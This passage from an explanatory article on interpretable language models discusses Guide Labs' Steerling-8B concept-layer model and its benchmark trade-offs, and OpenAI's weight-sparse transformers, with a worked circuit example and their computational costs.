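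A fixed change in an exponent can still have a growing effect, depending on what the exponent describes. If one quantity grows as C^0.50 and another as C^0.49, where C is the amount of computation, the ratio between them increases by 7% when C grows a thousandfold and by 15% when it grows a millionfold. Only tests on much larger models can show whether the penalty stays small.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how much the interpretable design lowers the score, because part of the gap may come from less training. The comparisons with and without the concept layer are more informative about that effect. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in both results, so independent tests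 would be valuable.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had seen no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for the most advanced systems. Steerling-8B is some evidence that they might. Its concept layer takes up only 4% of the parameters, and Guide Labs expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small transformers whose computation is meant to be easier to follow. Training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and there are far fewer paths to examine. In Steerling-8B, only the last step is readable, and the rest of the transformer is as hard to trace as usual.

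The researchers tested these models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, an early neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head copies this information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. Across the tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

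Sparse models require much more additional computation than a concept layer does. The researchers estimated that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the models less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between simplicity and capability, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team also published early results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that investigators could study the ordinary model through the sparse one.
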